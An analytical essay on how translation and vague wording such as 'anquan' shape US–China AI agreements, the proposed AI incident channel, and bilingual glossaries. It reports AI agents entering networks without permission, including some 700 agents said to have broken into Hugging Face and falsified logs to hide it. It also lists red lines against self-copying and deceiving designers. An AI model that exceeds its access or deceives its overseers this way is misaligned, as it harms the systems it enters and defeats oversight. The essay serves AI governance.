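Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. UDN reports that they also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which could give them a joint text on AI. Their latest joint statement, issued with Russia's president after a three-way summit in November, apparently isn't about AI. The Korea Times lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

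### Which differences come from translation

Nine differences between these texts are large enough to matter. Some come from a word with two meanings, some from wording the governments chose on purpose, and some from points that only one side reported. The table leaves out small variations, such as "by" and "in" November, which may not be deliberate.

| Meeting | English-language or American account | Chinese account | Cause |
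|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Safety risks" | Anquan risks | Word with two meanings |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Talks to improve AI safety | A dialogue, with no stated purpose | One side reports it |
| Geneva, 2024 | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" | Words chosen on purpose |
| Geneva, 2024 | Complaint about China's misuse of AI | Complaint about American restrictions | One side reports each |
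| Busan, 2025 | No mention of AI cooperation | AI as a promising field for cooperation | One side reports it |
| Washington, 2026 | "SI" | "AI" | Words chosen on purpose |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | "Safety risks" or "security risks" | Anquan risks | Word with two meanings |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Trump says both leaders want reasonable rules | No mention of rules | One side reports it |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Bessent says humans must be involved in military decisions | No mention of the military | One side reports it |

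Translation caused only two of the nine differences, the one at Bletchley and the one over anquan risks in Xi's Shenzhen sentence. The ambiguity at Bletchley did little harm because the signatories also named the dangers they meant. The two English versions of Xi's sentence both come from the Chinese side, so they don't show a disagreement with Washington. Even perfect translation would not have removed the other seven differences. Beijing's account, for example, contains nothing to compare with Bessent's claim.

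The exact count depends on how the cases are divided. Counting the two complaints in Geneva separately would make it two out of ten. The count also covers only what the governments chose to publish. Neither would have had much reason to mention a misunderstanding in New York if, for example, an interpreter had translated "security" as anquan and He Lifeng had then answered a question about stolen models with a plan for managing chatbots.

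## Whether unclear wording helps or harms an agreement

Negotiators sometimes choose a vague word because the other side would refuse a precise one. Anquan would be convenient in a US–China agreement on AI, since each government could interpret it to cover its own worries. Whether using it would be wise depends mainly on what officials would have to do as a result.

### The case for a vague word

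The argument has four steps:

1. Washington and Beijing disagree about which AI dangers an agreement should cover.
2. Neither will sign a text that settles the disagreement in the other's favour.
3. Both will sign a text whose wording is broad enough for each to read in its own way.
4. Once they have signed, officials keep meeting, and the two readings move closer together.

If all four are true, a vague agreement now is better than waiting for a precise one.

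The first two steps are fairly well supported. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it very difficult for them to act together. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The third step also looks right, since both governments accepted a channel for "incidents" in September without defining the term.

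The claim that talks narrow the gap has less support. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as a model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But talks can last for decades without anyone changing their mind, and a broad word like anquan makes it harder to keep the scope narrow.

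### The case against

The opposing argument is that unclear wording will lead each government to believe the other promised more than it did. When they discover the misunderstanding, each will suspect the other of cheating and trust its later promises less, even the clearly worded ones.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has a similar concern, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He wants both countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. For example, if both promised such control over cyber weapons, an American commander might approve each attack, while a Chinese commander might approve a list of targets in the morning and let software choose when to attack. Each commander would think he was keeping the promise, but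 would be alarmed to learn what the other was doing.

This has already happened in a minor way. ABC News reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", although Beijing has said only that it respects the name. This did no harm, but overstating a Chinese promise to report accidents would have been more serious.

The argument assumes that the governments don't notice the difference in meaning when they sign. If both know they read a word differently and sign anyway, neither has been misled, though their successors and their publics may be. An ambiguity that only one side has noticed is therefore more dangerous than one both have accepted.

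### What "acknowledges" did for Taiwan

The best-known example of deliberate ambiguity between the two countries concerns Taiwan. When President Richard Nixon visited China in 1972, Beijing claimed the island. Washington had a defence treaty with the government in Taiwan, which claimed to be the rightful government of all China. In the joint statement that ended the visit, the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believe there is one China, according to the passage quoted in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué*. The rest of the sentence adds that they consider Taiwan part of China. This wording fairly described what both governments claimed without obliging Washington to agree with them.

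When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text of the *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic* (American Institute in Taiwan, 1979) again used "acknowledges", but the Chinese verb changed.

| Communiqué | What the sentence is about | English verb | Chinese verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | The view that Taiwan is part of China | "acknowledges" | 认识到 (renshi dao), "is aware" |
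| 1979 | The same view | "acknowledges" | 承认 (chengren), "admits" or "recognises" |
| 1979 | Beijing as the government of China | "recognizes" | 承认 (chengren) |

In the English version of the 1979 text, the United States recognised a government but only acknowledged a claim to territory, while the Chinese version uses the same verb for both.

Officials in Washington discovered this late. Michel Oksenberg, who handled China on President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff, told his superiors in a memo that they had worked entirely from the English and never seen the Chinese translation (Oksenberg, 1979, *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*). American diplomats in Beijing had noticed the new verb, chengren, on the day the communiqué was announced. They did not raise the alarm, partly because the Chinese assured them that it made no difference, and several dictionaries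 supported this. Oksenberg expected linguists to object that chengren was stronger. He suggested replying that both sides had negotiated in English, that the United States had signed nothing, and that the British also used "acknowledge" for chengren.

Chinese leaders had understood the difference between "recognize" and "acknowledge" for years. Taipei Times (2024) quotes an American record of a conversation in which China's premier, Zhou Enlai, described the British position as "Not recognize, but acknowledge" and added that lawyers might see a slight difference. So both sides knew in 1972 what Washington was withholding, but in 1979 the White House knew only one of the two texts, while Beijing knew both.

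The ambiguity allowed the two countries to open embassies and build up a large trade, while the United States kept unofficial ties with Taiwan and continued to sell it weapons. The two governments would probably not have agreed on a precise sentence about Taiwan.

It also had a drawback, because nearly half a century of talks has not reconciled the two readings. Soon after the announcement, Warren Christopher, a senior American diplomat, told the Senate that Washington regarded the English text as binding, as quoted in *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations*. An opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *China, Taiwan and the US*, says that the Chinese regard the American reading as word games, and warns that these could have deadly consequences. In Global Times' account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese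 independence. Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington for years to say "opposes" instead.

The Taiwan case therefore supports the claim that a vague word lets both sides sign, but not the claim that talks then narrow the gap. The arrangement survived anyway, probably because "acknowledges" didn't require anyone to do anything in particular. In a third communiqué, in 1982, the United States did address its conduct, saying it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Beijing treats this as a promise, whereas Washington says it depended on China's continued commitment to a peaceful settlement. Every large arms sale since has given the two governments another reason to accuse each other of bad faith.

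### What treaty law would do

If the United States and China signed an AI treaty in Chinese and English, lawyers would handle differences between the two texts under Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Both texts have equal authority unless the treaty or another agreement between the parties makes one prevail. Lawyers must presume that the terms mean the same in each language. If a comparison still shows a difference, they first use the ordinary methods of interpretation, such as reading the word in context and looking at the treaty's purpose and drafting history. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

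Suppose such a treaty obliged each country to report "AI security incidents", and the Chinese text used anquan for "security". An American engineer would take the English to mean attacks, while the Chinese also covers accidents. The two texts would agree if both were read as covering only attacks, or if both were read as covering accidents too. If the treaty's purpose was to stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, the wider meaning fits better. The United States would then have to report accidents, although its negotiators had accepted a word that suggested only attacks.

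The United States lost a case this way in 2001. Two years earlier, the International Court of Justice had ordered it to try to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, but the state executed him. American lawyers argued that such orders weren't binding, partly because the English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought" to be taken. The French text uses *doivent*, "must". The court applied the rule in Article 33 and decided that its orders were binding, since otherwise it couldn't do its job. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but the court treated this rule as customary law, which also binds states outside the convention. China joined the convention in 1997.

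None of this applies to a readout or a fact sheet. Article 33 covers treaties whose text the parties have confirmed as final in each language, and a fact sheet is one government's description. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House's "SI incidents" and the State Council's "AI incidents" are therefore not two versions of one treaty, and lawyers don't have to presume that they mean the same thing. The 1979 communiqué is a harder case, because a joint communiqué can be a treaty if the parties meant it to bind them. But if it were one, Christopher couldn't have made the English text prevail simply by saying so.

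### An AI agent in a Chinese hospital

A vague word could do the most damage in the planned incident channel. Suppose an American company is testing how well its AI agent can hack into a practice network. Somebody has left the network connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent gets into a hospital's systems in Chengdu and copies patient records but breaks nothing. This is plausible, since an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026.

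The company would call this an accident, because nobody told the agent to enter a hospital. The hospital's technicians would see a foreign intruder copying medical records and would probably call it an attack. They couldn't tell from their own logs whether a company, a gang or an intelligence agency had sent it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raises this problem. He thinks a hotline could help, but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

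In Chinese, the event is a 网络安全事件 (wangluo anquan shijian), a "network anquan incident", whoever caused it. China's 2017 national emergency plan defines such incidents by the damage to networks or data and the effect on society, and lists human action, faulty software and natural disasters among the causes. An official can therefore use the term within minutes, before anyone knows what the agent's owners intended. The breadth of anquan is an advantage here, because English speakers who insist on separating safety from security may lose hours finding out which kind of incident it was.

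The Chinese term doesn't settle whether anyone must tell a foreign government. Inside China, the hospital would have to report a serious intrusion to the authorities within hours. In the United States, the company may be the only one that knows the agent is its own. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. No published text yet obliges either government to notify the other.

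#### Where to set the threshold

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Chengdu agent's access alone would meet this test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical damage or economic losses, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. By that standard, Washington would not have to report the copied records.

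Washington's silence would be risky if Beijing had already found the intruder. Under Triolo's trigger, both governments would know that a call was due, so a missing call would suggest that Washington either didn't know about the intrusion or was hiding something. If the trigger were vague, Chinese officials couldn't tell whether the Americans were hiding an attack or had honestly decided that the event was too small to count. But Triolo's trigger could produce a great many calls about harmless events, and companies would dislike having their mistakes passed to a rival government. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

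Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose a higher threshold, under which an AI system would have to endanger life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They want the channel to handle malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by people outside government, and to leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. This should make it easier to keep the channel open during a dispute. They point out that calls on the existing Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided in 2001.

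But at first, nobody in Beijing would know whether the intrusion was a state's hostile act. Chinese officials would need the channel most while they were still unsure whether they were allowed to use it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings avoids this problem by counting both accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks as possible incidents. She also told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. One could combine the proposals by letting either side call about any suspicious intrusion and moving the matter elsewhere once the evidence pointed to a state.

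### The same channel and a chatbot

Now suppose the company's chatbot, part of a translation app with many users in China, starts telling them about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The company would say the chatbot is working well. But China bans this political content, and the 2017 emergency plan has a category for it, 信息内容安全事件 (xinxi neirong anquan shijian), "information content anquan incidents". A Chinese official could therefore call both the hospital intrusion and the chatbot's answers an anquan incident.

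Several thresholds would exclude the chatbot, but one would not. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a notification system for AI incidents "threatening national security" in September's talks. Chinese law treats political security as the root of national security, so this threshold is less restrictive than it sounds in English. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* adds that the system could cover AI actions that the other country might mistake for an attack. The table applies these thresholds to the chatbot and to two versions of the hospital case.

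| Threshold | Agent copies records | Agent shuts the hospital down | Chatbot discusses Tiananmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes | No |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Threat to national security (Lim and Kok) | Unclear | Probably | Yes for Beijing, no for Washington |
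| Action that could look like an attack (Tom's Hardware) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if Beijing suspects propaganda |

If the governments adopted the national security threshold, Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking the agreement by not reporting the chatbot. The accusation would surprise Washington, since American officials would struggle to justify helping Chinese censors to Congress. Alternatively, Beijing might send so many complaints about chatbots that American officials stopped reading them closely and missed a message about a hospital. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the Cyberspace Administration of China could help run the Chinese side. The agency has the technical knowledge, but it also polices online content every day.

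Beijing may never try this. Its published name for the channel refers to AI incidents without using anquan, and Xi has not named political security in his speeches to foreigners on AI. Chinese officials may also prefer not to tell Washington which answers embarrass them. But the September texts do not exclude content, so American negotiators would be relying on Chinese restraint.

### Which words can stay open

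A sentence like "AI should always remain under human control" can stay vague without doing much harm, because no official has to decide urgently whether it applies, and the two governments can discuss any difference in meaning at their next meeting. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the realistic goal for now is just to talk about how each country sees the risks. A word that covers accidents, misuse and political security may even help such talks, because each side can raise its own concerns.

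A duty to notify, by contrast, needs clear wording. The official on duty has to decide quickly, usually with poor information and nobody to ask, and the other government will judge her by what it thinks she promised. The trigger therefore has to name events that she can recognise without knowing who caused them or why, and both governments have to agree whether those events include banned content. Elmgren and Koh would make notification voluntary, which lowers the legal stakes but not the practical ones, because Chinese officials who found the agent in Chengdu would still have to decide what Washington's silence meant.

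Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is harder to classify. "No major military operation" without a human being involved sounds like a statement of intent, which could stay vague. But if commanders are supposed to obey it, they need to know before an attack begins which operations are "major".

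## Glossaries and other ways to fix meanings

Washington and Beijing have published no common glossary of AI terms, so an officer can't look up which military operations count as "major". Experts have tried to fill this gap unofficially. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said at a public event that participants noticed early on that they couldn't understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions. His remarks are transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

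### Two lists side by side

The American and Chinese teams wrote parallel glossaries. They discussed their first six terms in Munich on 18 February 2024: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, without trying to agree on a shared definition of any term.

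Both glossaries are unofficial and came out in August 2024. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), quotes the Pentagon's dictionary and directives wherever it can. The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 numbered entries and draws on military reference works, national standards and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations. Retired colonels and professors from a military university helped write it.

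The teams turned to risks at their next Munich meeting, in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they proposed 20 terms and that each team defined nine. In March 2025, Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary: catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", strategic stability and dual-use technology. It added "loss of control" on 20 January 2026, the same day Tsinghua CISS published Li Qiang's entry on shikong.

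The table compares four terms. The Chinese definition of controllability comes from the 2024 glossary.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human action | No single definition; an "unacceptable" one is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human prediction |
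| Meaningful human control | People make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |
| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, evaluate, interrupt or stop an AI system, and remain responsible for it |
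| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee an AI system | An AI system doesn't work towards the intended goals, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene |

Suppose a drone finds and attacks tanks by itself, but an officer can call it back at any time. It is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, but not an "unacceptable" one by the Chinese definition, because somebody can stop it. If a Chinese diplomat called for a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, that ban would leave this drone legal, which an American who knew only the Pentagon's definition wouldn't expect. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so the ban might not restrict them much.

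The Chinese and American definitions of meaningful human control differ in a way that matters for any promise about military AI. An officer who confirms every step on a screen, without knowing enough to judge whether the strike is lawful, meets the Chinese definition but not the American one. An officer who thoroughly understands a well-tested weapon and sends it to search a wide area for radar stations may meet the American definition even though nobody confirms each strike. CISS adds that the phrase is not an official military term in China.

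The two teams give "controllability" and kekong different scopes, though the words seem easy to match. The American glossary puts the ability to switch a system off under "governability", a term from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, while the Chinese entry puts it under controllability. An American could therefore call a model governable but not controllable if it always stops when told to but nobody understands how it reaches its decisions. The Chinese entry doesn't mention foreign suppliers, so it evidently refers to human control and not independence from American chips. Under this entry, controllable AI should also meet legal standards, which in China include rules on political content.

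The American definition of "loss of control" is close to the second half of Li's but has no equivalent of the first half, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that merely invents a court ruling. It is still broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly.

The American team itself uses "out of control" broadly in one of its nine terms. An out-of-control military crisis can begin with a technical chain reaction that governments can't stop. It can also begin when a government uses a military AI system, even one that works perfectly, and neither side can tell which actions will make matters worse. A Chinese speaker would naturally call such a crisis shikong.

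### The missing entry

Neither "safety" nor "security" is among the nine terms or has its own entry elsewhere in the American glossary. The 2024 Chinese glossary has no entry for anquan either. CISS's announcement doesn't list the eleven terms that the teams proposed in Munich but left undefined, so anquan may be among them. If it isn't, the reason may be that the project began with weapons and people rarely think an everyday word needs defining.

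The English version of the Chinese glossary has an entry for "drone" but none for anquan, which its translators presumably rendered as both "safely" and "secure". In one passage, acceptable autonomous weapons should be "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used". Two pages later, weapons should be "secure, reliable, manageable". Both passages cite the same Chinese paper for the United Nations.

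The entry on reliability is more helpful because it requires an AI system to have some resistance to malicious attacks, a property an engineer would call security. This makes the UN translators' choice of kekao ("reliable") for "secure" seem more reasonable than it did at first.

In June 2026, CISS published a further collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of the dialogue with Brookings, but its five essays are all by Chinese researchers, and none is a glossary. According to the introduction, there have been 14 rounds of talks and three terminology reports from each side. One author, Sun Chenghao, suggests extending the promise of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, and letting Track II experts start working out which weapons that means.

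Another essay in the collection gives reason to doubt that glossaries change how people write. Qi Haotian, who was on the Chinese glossary team in 2024, wrote in English in June 2026 that AI-assisted strikes make "loss of control and escalation" more likely in sensitive regions. The context makes clear that he meant a military confrontation could get out of hand, not an AI system. CISS had published a definition of the term for AI systems five months earlier, but Qi, one of its own experts, was still using the ordinary Chinese sense.

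At the January 2025 event, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, credited the glossary with the statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dates don't support this claim. According to Brookings, the teams had already reached a common understanding on this point before the official Geneva talks of May 2024, and published the glossary only in August. Their conversations may have helped the two governments, but it is hard to see how defining terms like "drone" and "neural network" contributed to a statement on nuclear weapons.

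### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear specialists had tried both matching words and agreeing on definitions years earlier. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English–Chinese and Chinese–English nuclear security glossary of about a thousand terms. It mainly pairs each term with its equivalent in the other language, which settled the interpreter's choice of word but not what either government meant by it. For example, the usual Chinese word for "deterrence" is 威慑 (weishe), which can also include forcing an opponent to do something. Two negotiators can agree on that translation and still disagree about whether a missile test is deterrence or a threat.

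At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2015 conference, the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises presented a glossary with agreed definitions of more than 200 terms. China led the work. The glossary mostly defines technical and legal terms, many of them taken from existing treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It largely leaves out disputed questions of doctrine, such as when a state may threaten to use nuclear weapons.

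Officials wrote the 2015 glossary, and the five governments later continued the project, so they presumably found it useful. Scientists wrote the 2008 glossary, although interpreters badly needed help with its subject. There is no well-known case of either glossary resolving a dispute between Washington and Beijing. They may still have prevented misunderstandings, but nobody would have recorded an interpreter choosing the right word.

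### Four remedies for one sentence

If both governments want to promise to "prevent AI anquan risks" (防范人工智能安全风险, fangfan rengong zhineng anquan fengxian), drafters could make the wording clearer in at least four ways.

| Remedy | New wording | What it removes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary entry | The same sentence, with definitions in an annex | Surprise at what the other side means | Which meaning counts, if each side keeps its own |
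| English word in brackets | "Prevent AI anquan (safety) risks" | Attacks on AI systems, for readers who follow the engineers' usage | Misuse and political content |
| Anbao | "Prevent AI anbao risks" | Accidents and most misaligned AI | Which deliberate acts count, and whether AI is the target or the guard |
| List of events | "Prevent AI systems from copying themselves, entering networks or disabling monitoring without permission" | Political content, and the need to know anyone's motive | How serious an event must be, who can give permission, and dangers not on the list |

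An American negotiator could learn from a parallel glossary that the Chinese definition of anquan includes political security, but she would still have to decide whether to sign. A single agreed definition would be more useful. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a general statement that anquan excludes political content, because Chinese law makes political security the root of national security. They might accept a definition that applies only "for the purposes of this agreement", since it wouldn't change the word's meaning anywhere else.

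Brackets are easy to add, and Chinese academics often use them for foreign terms, but the English word "safety" isn't precise enough to fix the meaning. Bengio's report puts malicious use under it, and TC260 has used "content safety" in English for rules that cover ideology. Translators sometimes keep both meanings visible instead. The newsletter ChinAI, for instance, published a translated Chinese report as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. That is a fair way to show English readers what the Chinese word covers, but in an agreement it would reproduce the original ambiguity in English.

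Anbao alone would exclude the danger that many foreigners most want to discuss, because nobody has attacked anything if an agent copies itself after its developers trained it badly. Anbao would work better beside anquan, as it does in the nuclear field. A promise to prevent AI "anquan and anbao risks" would translate "safety and security risks" well, and Chinese readers would probably take anquan in the narrower sense because anbao was beside it. Together the two words would again cover nearly everything, so the pair would help only if the governments attached different duties to each.

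The list of events avoids the word anquan altogether. "Copy itself" has an ordinary Chinese equivalent, 自我复制 (ziwo fuzhi), and a technician can see from a server that a model has made a copy, even without knowing why it did. The list doesn't cover a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen protests, but it also doesn't cover one that gives a gang instructions for making a virus, so drafters who wanted to cover misuse would have to add it.

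Even plain words such as "monitoring" need careful definition. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The agents had certainly entered without permission, but a lawyer could argue that they hadn't disabled monitoring, because the logs were still running, though with false entries. The wording "disabled or deceived" would close that gap. The word "monitoring" could also let political content back in, if a Chinese official counted a keyword filter as monitoring and treated its removal as an incident. To prevent that, the text would have to say that "monitoring" means watching what the AI system does.

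### Scientists who named behaviours

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have used this method in Chinese and English. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines. AI systems should not:

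- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase their own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by themselves that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- keep misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

None of these depends on whether anquan means safety or security. The first, second and fifth mainly describe misaligned AI and the third describes misuse, while the fourth could be either. Political security isn't on the list. The scientists could agree to leave it out more easily than diplomats could, because they weren't speaking for the Chinese government.

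The red lines also show that a named behaviour can be vague. An official can check whether a model has copied itself, but she has to judge how much power is too much when a line says "unduly". Several of the lines concern what a system is able to do, which developers have to test before release. An incident channel needs a narrower definition, limited to events that have already happened. A model that could copy itself but hasn't would cross a red line, but there would be no incident to report to Beijing.

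TC260 has since named similar behaviours in an official Chinese document, its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. They include AI improving itself, deceiving its evaluators and breaking out of test environments, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in a September 2026 interview in The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. These behaviours are a much better basis for a common list than the phrase "AI anquan risks", because an American laboratory tests for the same things. Like the earlier versions, 3.0 is guidance. TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao points out that independent evaluators have no enforceable right under the framework to continue monitoring.

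In February 2026, even the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue discussed a specific danger, the misuse of AI by non-state actors. The participants didn't need a glossary entry for anquan to know what they were discussing. Tsinghua CISS followed that round with a Chinese report on terrorists and criminal gangs.

### Is the gap political?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that the governments disagree because their interests differ, and that a better glossary won't make Beijing give up censorship or Washington give up export controls. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the glossary team in 2023, makes part of this argument in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). She writes that defining AI risk has become a new field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the definitions that suit them. In the full text on Tsinghua CISS's website, her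 examples include the American emphasis on existential risks from the most advanced models, which presents Silicon Valley as both the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. China, by contrast, calls AI safety a "global public good" that a few nations shouldn't monopolise.

The quarrel over "super intelligence" supports the case against glossaries. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes Trump's claim that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, which Beijing never adopted. Neither government misunderstood the other, and a glossary would only have told diplomats what they already knew, that the two names meant the same technology.

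Dong thinks competition between definitions is a necessary way to learn about an uncertain technology. Her experience in the glossary team suggests that definitions also have a more practical benefit. She told the Brookings event that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks, but the participants kept coming back to the question of which risks. Experts who write down their answers can at least find out whether they disagree about AI or only about the meaning of a word.

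The objection is also weaker for an incident channel than for a general promise. Washington and Beijing can disagree about the purpose of AI governance, or about what anquan means, and still agree that one should call the other when an AI agent enters a foreign hospital's network. They do have to agree on the list of events, so some of the political disagreement would return there. Beijing might ask to include hostile political content, and Washington would probably refuse. But each would then know what the other had refused, which it wouldn't if both had signed a sentence about anquan risks.

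The two governments might even agree on some categories of content. The 2024 Brookings article asks how they could clarify their intentions when a deepfake made in one country spreads in the other. American officials worry about fake videos before elections, and Chinese officials worry about fake videos of their leaders. The category "a fabricated video of a national leader" is narrow enough for both to recognise, and it wouldn't oblige an American company to report a truthful answer about Tiananmen.

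In September 2026, Liu Chong, who works at a Chinese think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, proposed common terms for dangerous autonomy, security incidents and the point at which developers should halt training. Definitions could help a good deal with the first two, since both governments could list what an agent did and how much damage followed. They would help less with halting training, because even if both governments understood "stop when the model deceives its testers" the same way, the one whose companies were ahead might still refuse to stop.
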